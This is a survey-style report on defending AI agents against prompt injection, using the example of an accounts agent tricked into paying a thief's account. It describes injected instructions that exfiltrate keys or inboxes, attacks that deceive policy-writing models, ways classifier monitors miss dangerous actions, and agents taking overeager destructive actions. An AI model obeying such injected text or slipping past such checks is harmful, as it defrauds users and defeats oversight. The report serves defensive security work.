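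AgentTrust's model can add blocks but never remove them, the reverse of auto mode's second stage, and its effect on errors is also reversed. On 300 test scenarios, adding the model cut the miss rate from 5.4% to 0.8% and raised the false-positive rate from 2.3% to 9.0%. On a second set of 630, the miss rate fell from 6.4% to 0.3% and the false-positive rate rose from 2.1% to 4.8%. Many of the new false positives were routine operations, such as copying files to a test server, that the model classified as risky because it had no information about the project.

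These rates are probably optimistic, because Yang wrote the rules, labelled the first set of scenarios alone, and added rules when the second set exposed gaps. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size, since taking the stricter of two verdicts can never increase the number of misses. A company can choose between the two arrangements according to which error would do it more harm. A programmer with good backups may prefer auto mode's arrangement, while a company whose agent makes payments has more reason to accept false alarms.

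### Shared errors

One objection to all these systems is that one language model is checking another. If the agent misreads a request, a judge trained on similar data may misread it the same way. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes that models used as evaluators can favour outputs like their own. The objection applies especially to auto mode, because Anthropic describes a version in which one Claude model judges the actions of another.

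Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous in 1% of sessions, and the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions. If the two models' errors are unrelated, harm occurs in 0.17% of sessions. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, the classifier will miss a larger share of the agent's dangerous actions than a test on other dangerous actions would predict, and harm will be more frequent.

Anthropic's 17% miss rate already includes some of this effect, because Claude had really attempted all 52 actions. The classifier missed only 5.7% of the synthetic data thefts, which did not come from an agent's mistaken judgment. Shared errors could explain this gap, but overeager actions may also be harder to judge, since it is usually clear that a user did not consent to a theft.

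Anthropic restricts what the judge reads. This works well against errors the judge picks up from the agent, such as accepting a persuasive excuse or following an injected instruction. It does little about errors that both models make independently from the same evidence. If both interpret "Clean up the PR" as permission for a forced push, the judge will still approve the push without seeing the agent's reasoning. A judge from a different developer might help, though it could also tend to interpret instructions the same way.

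Restricting the judge's input also makes some dangerous actions look harmless. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built pairs of coding tasks with the same request and the same command. In one task of each pair, the program that the command started would also destroy a file. They ran Claude Code's auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and an unrelated model from another developer as the agent. The classifier could not tell the two tasks in a pair apart, and harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% for an agent with no approval step in a different harness.

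A more cautious judge that read the full dialogue allowed harm in only 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, but it blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless ones. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox with no network access and gives the judge a short report of what changed. If the judge rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. Replacing Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper reduced the harm rate from 62.7% to 6.9%, and Caper blocked only 2.0% of the harmless tasks.

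Wu and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, and it includes no attacker who tries to detect the sandbox or delay the damage. Their method also depends on being able to undo the action. A trial run can reveal that a program deletes files, but a bank transfer cannot be tested this way, and a simulated transfer would not reveal who owns the receiving account.

### A payment that matches the request

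Suppose the user tells the accounts agent to pay this week's invoices. The agent has read the thief's email and proposes to pay a real invoice, for the right amount, to the new account. A classifier like auto mode's would receive the request and the payment call, which are consistent with each other. The user never mentioned an account number, so the classifier can't determine whether the agent took it from the register, took it from an email or made it up. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap when an agent acts on "job abc123" and the user never named that job. The classifier can't determine where the name came from. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance to injection.

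A strict classifier could block every account number that the user had not typed, but it would also block nearly all legitimate payments. A lenient one would allow the fraudulent payment. If a supplier really has changed banks, the resulting call looks just like the fraudulent one, so the classifier can't tell them apart, just as a text filter can't distinguish two identical emails.

Guardrails can fail by blocking too much. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether guardrails respect differences in authorisation, and found that one version blocked every forbidden action but also kept rejecting lawful requests. It recommends fixing a list of lawful requests in advance, such as routine refunds, and refusing any change to a guardrail that would make it reject any of them. The accounts agent's list should include paying a supplier after a clerk has confirmed the supplier's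 change of bank.

AlignmentCheck would have slightly more evidence, because the agent might write in its reasoning that the supplier has a new account. But its judge has standard instructions to accept an action when in doubt, and paying an invoice is clearly related to the user's request. AgentTrust's rules mostly concern commands, files, credentials and cloud services. A payment that matches none of these rules would pass by default, unless the company added its own rule or the model judge flagged it.

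The gateway's lookup failed when the agent changed the supplier register before paying. An action classifier has a better chance of catching the attack in that case. Auto mode's classifier receives the agent's earlier tool calls, so it could detect that the agent had just replaced the supplier's account number without the user asking it to.

The classifier would do better still with facts from a source that the attacker does not control. Anthropic did something similar for code after Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found attacks that the classifier missed. The company began giving the classifier details such as whether a code repository is public. Together with other changes, this cut the miss rate on Apollo's attacks from 12% to 7%. For a payment, the harness could look up the account number that a clerk last confirmed. Ordinary code could then compare it with the number in the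 proposed call more reliably than a language model could.

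## Permission rules enforced outside the model

A permission rule is a fixed rule that ordinary code, in the harness or at a gateway, uses to allow or refuse each tool call the agent proposes, based on the tool's name, the arguments and the context. For example, the code can check that the account number in a payment matches the one a clerk last confirmed, which takes no judgement. Persuasive wording in an email has no effect on that code. But a person or a model has to write the rules, and they need to be strict enough to stop an attacker while still letting the agent do its job.

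### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Under the principle of least privilege, a program has only the rights that its current task requires. Under default deny, the system refuses any action that no rule allows. Narisetty and colleagues trace both ideas to design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975. Default deny makes mistakes easier to notice, because the agent's work stops and somebody complains when a company forgets to allow something the agent needs. In a system that allows actions by default, a company that forgets to forbid something dangerous sees no sign of the mistake until an attacker finds it.

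Least privilege matters for agents because an attacker can easily turn them into confused deputies, which use their own legitimate rights on someone else's behalf. Suppose a compiler has permission to write to the folder that holds a computer's billing records. A user without that permission asks the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrites the records. Checking the compiler's identity would not prevent this, because the compiler is allowed to write there.

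A thief with no access to a company's bank account can email the accounts agent, which does have access, and try to get it to pay him. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. Least privilege reduces what a confused deputy like this agent can do, but an agent whose job is to make payments must keep the right to make them. A useful rule therefore has to restrict the arguments of the call as well as the choice of tool.

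### A rule for the accounts agent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system of permission rules for agents. In a simplified version of their notation, the company's policy could be:

```
forbid  edit_register
allow   read_email
allow   find_supplier
allow   pay  when  account in [1001, 1002, 1003]  and  amount <= 5000
```

The three numbers stand for accounts that a clerk has confirmed. Suppose the agent has read the thief's email and proposes to pay €1,840 to account 9417. The code evaluates the call as follows:

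1. It selects the rules that name the tool `pay`. There is only one here. If there were several, it would try the "forbid" rules first.
2. It puts the call's values into the conditions. The amount is below the limit, but 9417 is not in the list. Both conditions must be true, so the rule does not apply.
3. No other rule covers the call, so the code refuses it by default.
4. The harness sends the agent an error message that gives the reason and repeats the user's request, so the agent can carry on with the other invoices. Progent can also be set to stop the agent or ask the user.

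This rule stops a payment that a text filter or an action classifier might well have let through. It does not identify the fraud, so it would also refuse an honest supplier's new account until a clerk had confirmed it. The rule uses its own copy of the list, which the agent has no tool for changing, whereas the gateway described earlier looked up accounts in a register that the agent could edit.

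### Progent's model-written policies

A single policy can't suit every task. An agent needs to send email when the user says "email Alice an update", but not when the user asks for a summary of unread messages. Progent therefore has a language model write a policy for each task and revise it as the agent works. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to do whatever is in Alice's email "TODOs for the week":

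1. Before the agent reads anything, the model writes a policy from the user's request and the list of tools. The policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes allowing the agent to read emails, look up the account and post to Slack.
3. The lookup returns the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient.
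4. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The agent obeys, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent refuses the call.

The model that revises the policy reads untrusted text, so an attacker can try to deceive it too. Progent limits the damage by checking every revision with ordinary code. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if:

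*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

To check this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The solver searches for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse. If such a call exists, the revision is an expansion, as in step 2, and needs approval. Otherwise it is a narrowing, as in step 3. The company can have a person decide on expansions, or set Progent to accept or refuse them automatically. The agent's permissions cannot grow without approval, even if an attacker completely deceives the model.

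Even with this guarantee, the starting policy can be too broad. If a user asks the accounts agent to pay this week's invoices without naming account numbers, the model might start with a policy that allows payments to any account. After the agent reads the thief's email, the model might narrow the policy to allow payments only to the thief's account. The solver would accept this change because the old policy already allowed every payment that the new one allows.

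A company can prevent this with what Progent calls a generic policy, a set of fixed rules that take priority over the model's. If a generic rule forbids a call, the model cannot allow it. But if no generic rule applies to a call, Progent passes it on to the model's policy instead of refusing it. The "allow" rule for payments would therefore not be enough as a generic rule. The company would have to write it as two prohibitions:

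```
forbid  pay  when  not (account in [1001, 1002, 1003])
forbid  pay  when  not (amount <= 5000)
```

### How well Progent works

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o running the agent and writing the policies, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues left out two of the benchmark's attacks, which are meant to make the agent prefer one legitimate hotel over another, because Progent is not designed to stop them.

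In this evaluation, Progent also approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. A careful user would have refused some expansions, so the 1.0% rate is more impressive in that respect. But automatic approval also meant that the solver's check blocked nothing, so the result is evidence that GPT-4o wrote good policies and doesn't test the guarantee against unapproved expansions.

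Other settings suggest what each part contributes. The starting policy alone, without revisions, reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%. Refusing all expansions gave the lowest rate of any automatic setting, and human review reduced it to zero. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, so a reviewer would have little to read. But the human review result assumes the reviewer rejects any expansion that adds a malicious address, and a clerk looking at account 9417 could not tell it was malicious without calling the supplier.

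*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people often make mistakes when writing policies by hand. It adds that hostile text in a tool result may lead the update step to relax the rules. The solver protects against this only if someone refuses the expanded permissions. Shi and colleagues tested this with three adaptive attacks, including one that told the policy writer to permit the tools the attacker needed. They report that attack success rose only marginally, even when every expansion was approved.

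### An independent rerun

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues reran Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both agent and policy writer. They used the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments, leaving out the travel environment because the model kept getting stuck in long loops there. They repeated the experiment three times. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a harmless, already authorised step to try to get the policy writer to allow it.

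| Workplace | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent with adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

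Progent again stopped most attacks, but it hindered the agent much more than in the original tests. Average task completion fell from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. In the workspace tests, Progent halved task completion without improving security, because no attack succeeded even without a defence. In banking, it stopped nine in ten of the attacks that succeeded without a defence, and it did not reduce task completion. The small model may have written worse policies than GPT-4o, but the rerun did not test the two models' policies separately.

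The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the ordinary one, which suggests that it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think the milder wording meant to deceive the policy writer also made the agent less likely to obey. The comparison is also based on small numbers. In Slack, the two rates correspond to 13 and 5 successes in 120 attempts, which came from running the same 40 cases three times.

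The work has not been peer reviewed, and its authors are from LaunchSafe, a company building security tools on the same principle. They describe the result as preliminary and say a stronger attack, or one that uses only tools the policy already allows, could still succeed.

### Rules that the user confirms

Progent asks for approval when a new need arises during the task. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) moves the main approval to the start. A model proposes rules from the user's request before any tool runs, and the user can correct them before they take effect. The operator can add base rules, such as a ban on reading stored credentials, that neither the model nor the user can override. If the rules neither clearly allow nor forbid a call, the agent waits for the user to decide.

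In the ClawGuard paper's example, a user wants a summary of three blog posts saved in a reports folder. The confirmed rules allow access to the blog's address and that folder but forbid shell commands. One of the posts contains an instruction to send the user's private key to an outside server. When the agent tries to follow it, ClawGuard can block the call either because it is a shell command or because it reads from the folder where the keys are stored.

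Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five recent models. On standard benchmarks for injection through web pages and documents, each model already resisted at least 92% of the attacks without ClawGuard, so there was little left to prevent. Attacks hidden in skills, which are packages of instructions that users install to extend an agent, were much more successful. ClawGuard raised the average share of these attacks that failed from 57% to 87%. On two benchmarks for attacks through MCP tools, the share rose from 62% to 90% and from 76% to 94%.

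When all approval requests were automatically refused, agents with ClawGuard completed 87.4% as many ordinary tasks as agents without it. This rose to 95.1% when up to three requests per task were granted. All requests were refused in the security tests, so those results don't show how well ClawGuard blocks attacks at the higher completion rate. The tests also didn't involve real users. A user who approved requests as readily as people do in Claude Code might let through some of the attacks that were automatically refused.

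### AIRGuard and the source of authority

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes "authority confusion", a failure close to the confused deputy. It occurs when an agent treats something it has read as sufficient reason to act. The paper's principle is "Data can inform; only authority can authorize." The accounts agent can learn from the supplier's email that an account number has changed, but the email can't authorise a payment to the new one.

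AIRGuard records who issued each grant of authority, which agent it applies to, which actions and targets it covers, and when it expires. Only the user, a trusted policy or explicit consent can create a grant, so a web page or tool result cannot. When the agent proposes a call, AIRGuard identifies the kind of action, its target, its expected effect and the material that prompted it, then checks whether a grant covers it. For sensitive actions, it also estimates the risk and may inspect, isolate or block the action if the estimate is high. A low risk estimate doesn't authorize an action that no grant covers.

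With Claude Sonnet 4.6, AIRGuard cut the attack success rate from 36.3% to 5.5% on AgentTrap, a benchmark of attacks through third-party skills and their helper files. Completion of harmless tasks fell from 88% to 84%. The drop in completion was larger on DTAP-150, which covers work in areas such as finance, law and telecoms. With Claude Haiku 4.5, completion of harmless tasks there fell from 94% to 76%, while attack success fell from 18% to 6%.

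Qin and colleagues also tested adding the policy to the model's prompt as advice. On DTAP-150 with GPT-5.4-mini, this cut attack success from 22% to 17% and had no effect on completion of harmless tasks. The full system, which checks calls outside the model, cut attack success to 4% but reduced completion of harmless tasks from 86% to 75%. The full system does more than enforce the policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement, but the difference in attack success is large.

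AIRGuard depends more on judgement than a fixed list of accounts does. Of 17 attacks that still succeeded against two GPT models on AgentTrap, 11 did so because AIRGuard did not identify the decisive action as dangerous.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Permission rules govern individual calls, while two widely used heuristics cover which abilities an agent should have. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the user's data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

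Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft, taking an email assistant as its example. As quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the rule is that an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

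Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three properties should work under human approval. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting a file or making a payment, even if no data leaves the company. The accounts agent has all three, so a person would have to supervise it.

Both heuristics are easy to apply at the design stage, before anyone has written a detailed policy. Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor, called them "helpful heuristics" for limiting damage but said that research had already found attacks that work with only two of the properties, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The article does not identify the research. Two properties can be enough if, for example, an agent reads public comments and can edit the company's website, because it could publish a stranger's false announcement without access to private data.

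Meta partly allows for this by claiming only that the rule avoids the "highest impact consequences" of injection. But the accompanying diagram labels every combination of two properties "Safe", which is too strong.

### Harm built from permitted calls

Suppose a dishonest supplier whose account is already on file sends ten €4,900 invoices for work it never did. The agent proposes ten payments, each to a confirmed account and below the €5,000 limit. The rule allows all of them, and the company loses €49,000.

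Progent's conditions apply to the arguments of one call at a time, so they can't add up a series of payments. A monitor that keeps a history could enforce a weekly limit for each supplier. AIRGuard keeps a history and checks for dangerous sequences, such as reading a secret and then sending data over the network. But tracking history only helps with patterns somebody has anticipated, and a weekly limit would still let through any fraud below it. To stop the false invoices, the rule would need another trusted fact, such as a purchase order showing that the company had ordered the work.

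In other cases, the harm is in the content of a permitted action. One attack that still succeeded against ClawGuard used an instruction hidden in a document-editing skill. The instruction, presented as company policy, was to delete paragraphs containing words such as "climate" or "diversity". The user had asked the agent to edit the document, so the rules had to allow editing, and no fixed rule about tools and files could separate the harmful edits from the ones the user wanted.

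Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the privileges a task needs. They leave out the two hotel attacks because, they argue, an attacker who controls the hotel information could falsify it and deceive a human reader too. This is a fair account of what permission rules can do, but attackers can still use the excluded attacks. Fogel said that in some attacks, lists of allowed commands had made exploitation easier because the commands the agent needed were already approved.

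### Tasks whose needs cannot be listed in advance

When a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice asks in her email, nobody can write the full permission policy until the agent has read the email. Alice's legitimate requests and an attacker's instructions both arrive as text in a tool result, and both require new permissions. The agent can't finish the job if Progent refuses every new permission, but approving them all would remove the protection that the solver's check provides. Asking a person to decide works only if that person can tell which requests are legitimate and keeps reading them carefully.

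*AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark for less predictable work of this kind. It has 60 user tasks involving software projects, shopping and daily life, in which the agent may need to follow helpful instructions it finds along the way. Nearly all the defences that had done almost perfectly on earlier benchmarks struggled on it. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it documents that the systems it re-evaluated, including Progent, had difficulty assigning the right policy and blocked legitimate actions.

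*AutoDojo* (2026) sorts the same 60 tasks by how much the user's request leaves open. Only 18 are fully specified. Another 30 leave out some values the agent will need, such as a recipient or an amount, and the other 12 leave open which actions to take. A policy written from the request alone would be incomplete or very broad for 70% of the tasks. CaMeL, a defence that works out the agent's plan from the user's request, had an attack success rate of zero with every model tested on AgentDyn, but it also completed none of the tasks.

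A company can reduce the problem by restricting tools according to the harm they can do. In the AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools freely and applied the model-written policy to the rest. The accounts agent could likewise search emails and look up suppliers without restriction, while its payments stayed limited to confirmed accounts. This suits the work because the agent may need to read almost anything to understand an invoice, but the list of accounts it should pay changes slowly. When a new supplier sends its first invoice, the agent can read it and prepare the payment, and a clerk confirms the account before any money moves.

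## Tracking where data and instructions came from

A permission rule can check whether an account number is on a list of confirmed accounts, but not how the agent got the number. A provenance label records where a piece of data came from, and the harness copies the label onto whatever the agent derives from that data. A company that uses labels can block payments to any account number that came from an email. Security engineers call the general method information-flow control.

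### The integrity rule

Military computer security once dealt mainly with who could read secrets. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote at MITRE for the US Air Force, extended it to who could change data. Biba distinguished direct attacks, in which one program overwrites another's data, from indirect ones, in which a malicious program supplies data that another program then uses. The thief's email is an indirect attack. Stopping an indirect attack requires knowing "both the ultimate source and transfer path" of the information at every access.

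One of Biba's policies, the low-water-mark policy, gives every process and every piece of data an integrity level. If *i*(*s*) is the level of a process and *i*(*o*) the level of a piece of data, there are two rules:

- after *s* reads *o*, the level of *s* becomes min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*o*));
- *s* may change *o* only if *i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*).

Narisetty and colleagues apply both rules to agents. When the model reads untrusted text, its integrity level drops, and from then on it may not authorise a trusted action. A stricter version would forbid the model from reading untrusted text at all, so an accounts agent could not open its email.

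### From the email to the blocked payment

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how to carry labels through the agent loop. In the simplest scheme there are two labels, trusted and untrusted, and anything derived from at least one untrusted item is untrusted. For the accounts agent, it would work like this:

1. The harness labels the operator's instructions and the user's request ("pay this week's invoices") as trusted.
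2. The agent opens the thief's email. Code wrapped around the email tool labels the message untrusted.
3. The harness sends the whole conversation to the model. It can't tell which parts of the input shaped the output, so it labels everything the model now writes as untrusted, including the new account number, 9417.
4. The model proposes to pay €1,840 to account 9417. The company's policy allows a payment only if the call and its arguments are trusted, so the code refuses it.

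The gateway described earlier allowed this payment because the agent had first copied the number into the supplier register. Labels block that route too, because untrusted data may not authorise a change to the register. If the change went through anyway and the register could store labels, the number would keep its label and a later lookup would return it as untrusted.

Labels can protect secrets in a similar way, including from leaks that involve no attacker. Each item's label lists who may read it, and only people on both lists may read anything derived from two items. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to know the figures yet, has also written. A reply written after reading both messages has the readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},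 so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own.

Step 3 is the weakness of the simple scheme, because once the agent has opened any supplier's email, the code blocks every payment, even to accounts a clerk has confirmed. Costa and colleagues found that, with no attack present, these checks cut task completion on AgentDojo's banking tasks from 98.8% to 37.5%.

### Two models instead of one

To avoid this, designers keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Willison proposed the basic arrangement, the dual-model pattern, in which a planning model calls the tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model without tools. Ordinary code stores the email in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can then use the quarantined model to extract the amount from that variable, and pass the result to the payment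 tool without reading it.

An injected instruction can therefore mislead only the quarantined model, which can't call any tools but can still return a false value. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks on control flow, which make the agent use a tool the task did not need, from attacks on data flow, which change the arguments of a tool the agent was going to use anyway. The dual-model pattern stops attacks on control flow. The supplier's email is an attack on data flow, since the user did ask for a payment and the thief only wants to change where it goes. If the planning model fills in the account number from the email, the thief gets the money without giving any instruction.

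### CaMeL

CaMeL, which the group behind AgentDojo published in 2025, combines the dual-model pattern with labels. For the accounts agent, it would run as follows:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes the whole plan as a short program: find this week's invoices, extract the supplier and the amount from each, get the account number, and pay.
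2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line and keeps the emails in variables.
3. Where a line needs something extracted from free text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and stores its answer.
4. The interpreter attaches a "capability" to each value. In CaMeL this is a label that records the value's source and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the capabilities of the arguments against the company's policy.

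If the plan takes account numbers from the register, 9417 never reaches the payment tool. If it takes them from the invoices, the check in step 5 rejects 9417 because the policy accepts only numbers from the register. The thief can't change the plan in either case, because the planning model finished it before anyone opened his email.

Narisetty et al. report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection succeeded within its threat model. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. He et al., who tested CaMeL as a rival to their own defence, found that it reduced task completion by about 20% and used about five times as many tokens. Different models may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results.

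CaMeL's plan is also its least flexible part, because it has to be complete before the agent reads anything. This helps explain why CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks.

### FIDES

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which a planning model chooses one tool call at a time and can react to the results. When a result arrives, code in the harness compares the label of each field with the label of the conversation so far. If a field would make the conversation less trusted, the harness stores it in a variable whose contents are hidden from the model. The other fields stay visible. In a list of emails, for example, the model could read sender addresses that the mail server has authenticated, but not the message bodies.

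The planning model can pass a hidden variable to a tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model process it. It can also read the variable itself, but then the conversation becomes untrusted and the policy blocks some tools for the rest of the run.

FIDES also lets the quarantined model answer in a restricted form. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, a choice among eight options carries three, and free text has no such limit. The label records the answer's type, so a policy can let a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text influence an action while blocking free text from the same source. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if there is one. The planning model receives only confirmation that there is a request, and a second query fills in the details without passing them to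 the planning model.

A one-bit answer is too small to carry a hidden command, but it may be enough for an attacker. Someone who wants to put a false meeting in the calendar only has to write a plausible request, and the answer will be "yes".

Policies can also set different rules for each argument. When the agent sends a message, FIDES can require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text. The accounts agent needs this because suppliers write the amounts on their own invoices, so a policy that required trusted data for every argument would block payment of any invoice that arrived by email. The company could let the agent take the amount from the invoice, up to a limit, but not the account number.

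Even the account number needs an exception. The agent finds it in the register by looking up a supplier name taken from the email. FIDES labels a tool's result according to both the tool's arguments and the data it reads, so it treats the number as untrusted. That is reasonable because the email's sender chose which supplier the agent looked up. The company could decide to accept any number the register returns. As with a permission rule that has a fixed list, an attacker could then choose which confirmed supplier gets paid but could not add a new account.

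Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. One fixed attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks switched off. With the checks on, AgentDojo recorded three successes, but the researchers inspected them and concluded that none was a real breach. Some of the cases they excluded across the test were harmful changes to text, which their policies do not cover. They also made the labels nearly perfect by marking as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks uses, which a company can't do for future attacks it doesn't know about.

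The table gives the share of tasks completed with no attack present. The last column is the plain average of the other four.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

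Hiding data selectively recovers eight of the points lost to the checks, or 16 with o1, an early reasoning model that handled the variables better. The remaining loss with GPT-4o is large. Some of it came from the model confusing variable names, which better models should do less. But much of the loss in banking was intended. About 44% of the banking tasks depend on what the agent finds in the data, and in several the agent must read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so FIDES refuses any transfer the file describes.

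### Adoption in products

Microsoft has begun adding information-flow control to its developer products, so far as an experiment. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's kit for building agents, where developers have to switch it on. GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, also has experimental label tracking behind a feature flag. According to Microsoft, the tracking does not yet cover all tools, and the only outside tool server it supports is GitHub's own.

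The company's main example is an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants. A stranger opens an issue (a bug report or request) in a public code repository and asks for information from a private one. An agent working for someone with access to both might post the private data in a public reply. Once the agent has read the issue and the private files, the conversation is labeled both untrusted and private, and the policy stops the agent from posting in public. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can continue without asking anyone.

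MCP's existing fields for extra information can hold labels. GitHub's MCP server can now attach labels to its results, and Microsoft has released a gateway that adds them for servers that do not. Microsoft says it will work with the MCP community on a proposal to standardise them. Neither announcement includes attack rates or task completion from real deployments, so they don't show how well labels work in daily use.

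### Asking what caused the call

Labeling treats any untrusted text the model has read as if it influenced the model's later calls. Causal attribution instead reruns the agent with part of its input changed to test whether the untrusted text caused a proposed call.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, remove the user's request. They reason that a hijacked agent acts on the injected instruction whatever the user asked for, while an agent that is working normally needs the request to know what to do. At each step, MELON does the following:

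1. It runs the agent as usual and records the tool calls it proposes.
2. It runs the model again on the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a neutral task that normally needs no tools.
3. It adds any tool calls from this second run to a store. The hijacked agent may finish some of the user's work before it turns to the attacker's, so the same call can appear later in the ordinary run.
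4. It converts each call into a vector φ, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares every proposed call *c* with every stored call *h*.

MELON reports an attack if any pair is more similar than a threshold θ:

φ(*c*) · φ(*h*) / (|φ(*c*)| |φ(*h*)|) > θ

Combined with a defence that adds text to the prompt, MELON cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 0.32% with GPT-4o, while the agent completed 68.7% of tasks.

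When the agent proposes a call, AttriGuard, developed by He and colleagues, repeats that step with the same user request and history. It rewrites the untrusted tool results to stop them from directing the agent while keeping the facts. It tries several strengths of rewriting, because a light rewrite may leave hidden instructions in place and a heavy one may remove facts that the task needs. If the agent proposes the same call again, or one with the same meaning, AttriGuard allows the original call. Otherwise it treats the call as the result of an injection.

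In He and colleagues' tests, no fixed attack succeeded, task completion fell by about 3%, and the agent used about twice as many tokens as an undefended one. Adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knew how the defence worked, succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other defences that had done well on fixed attacks. He and colleagues don't claim that their defence guarantees protection, because the agent still reads the untrusted text when it plans.

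Neither method is likely to stop the thief's email. The email contains no instruction, so MELON's second run, which lacks the request to pay invoices, would probably propose no payment, and MELON would find no match. AttriGuard's rewriting is meant to preserve facts, and the email presents the new account number as a fact, so the payment would probably still go through.

### Influence and authority

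Legitimate calls can also depend on what the agent has read. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from August, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice. The agent looks up her account number, and the result has to influence the transfer. But the user chose Alice, and the lookup tool has no authority to choose a different recipient. Measuring what influenced a call therefore doesn't establish whether the user authorised it.

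Ahad and colleagues tested this with a score modelled on CausalArmor, another defence based on causal attribution. They rebuilt the score from its published description because they could not obtain the code. To calculate it, they removed each part of the input to estimate how strongly that part supported the proposed call, then compared the support from the user with the support from untrusted text. The lower the score, the more the call looks like an attack.

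They wrote 24 cases about sending money, sending email, adding someone to a Slack workspace and adding someone to a meeting. Each case had two versions with an identical call. In one, the user supplied a necessary value, such as the account number, and in the other, a legitimate tool supplied it. In all 24 cases, the call scored as more like an attack when the value came from the tool. The score fell by an average of 1.18 points when Llama did the scoring and 1.01 when Gemma did.

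They then made the call unauthorised, for example by sending the money to Mallory instead of Alice. These calls scored as more suspicious than the authorised ones with values from tools, but only by 0.53 and 0.46 points on average. The score therefore contains information about attacks, but a harmless change moved it about twice as far as a harmful one. When the threshold was set to flag no authorised calls, the score caught 25% of the unauthorised calls with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

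AttriGuard did no better on these cases. A call that exactly matches one from the repeated run passes automatically, and most others go to a second, looser comparison. Ahad and colleagues ran 240 authorised and 240 unauthorised calls:

| | Authorised calls | Unauthorised calls |
|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically | 70 | 138 |
| Sent to the second comparison | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the second comparison | 112 | 86 |
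| Blocked in total | 113 (47.1%) | 87 (36.3%) |

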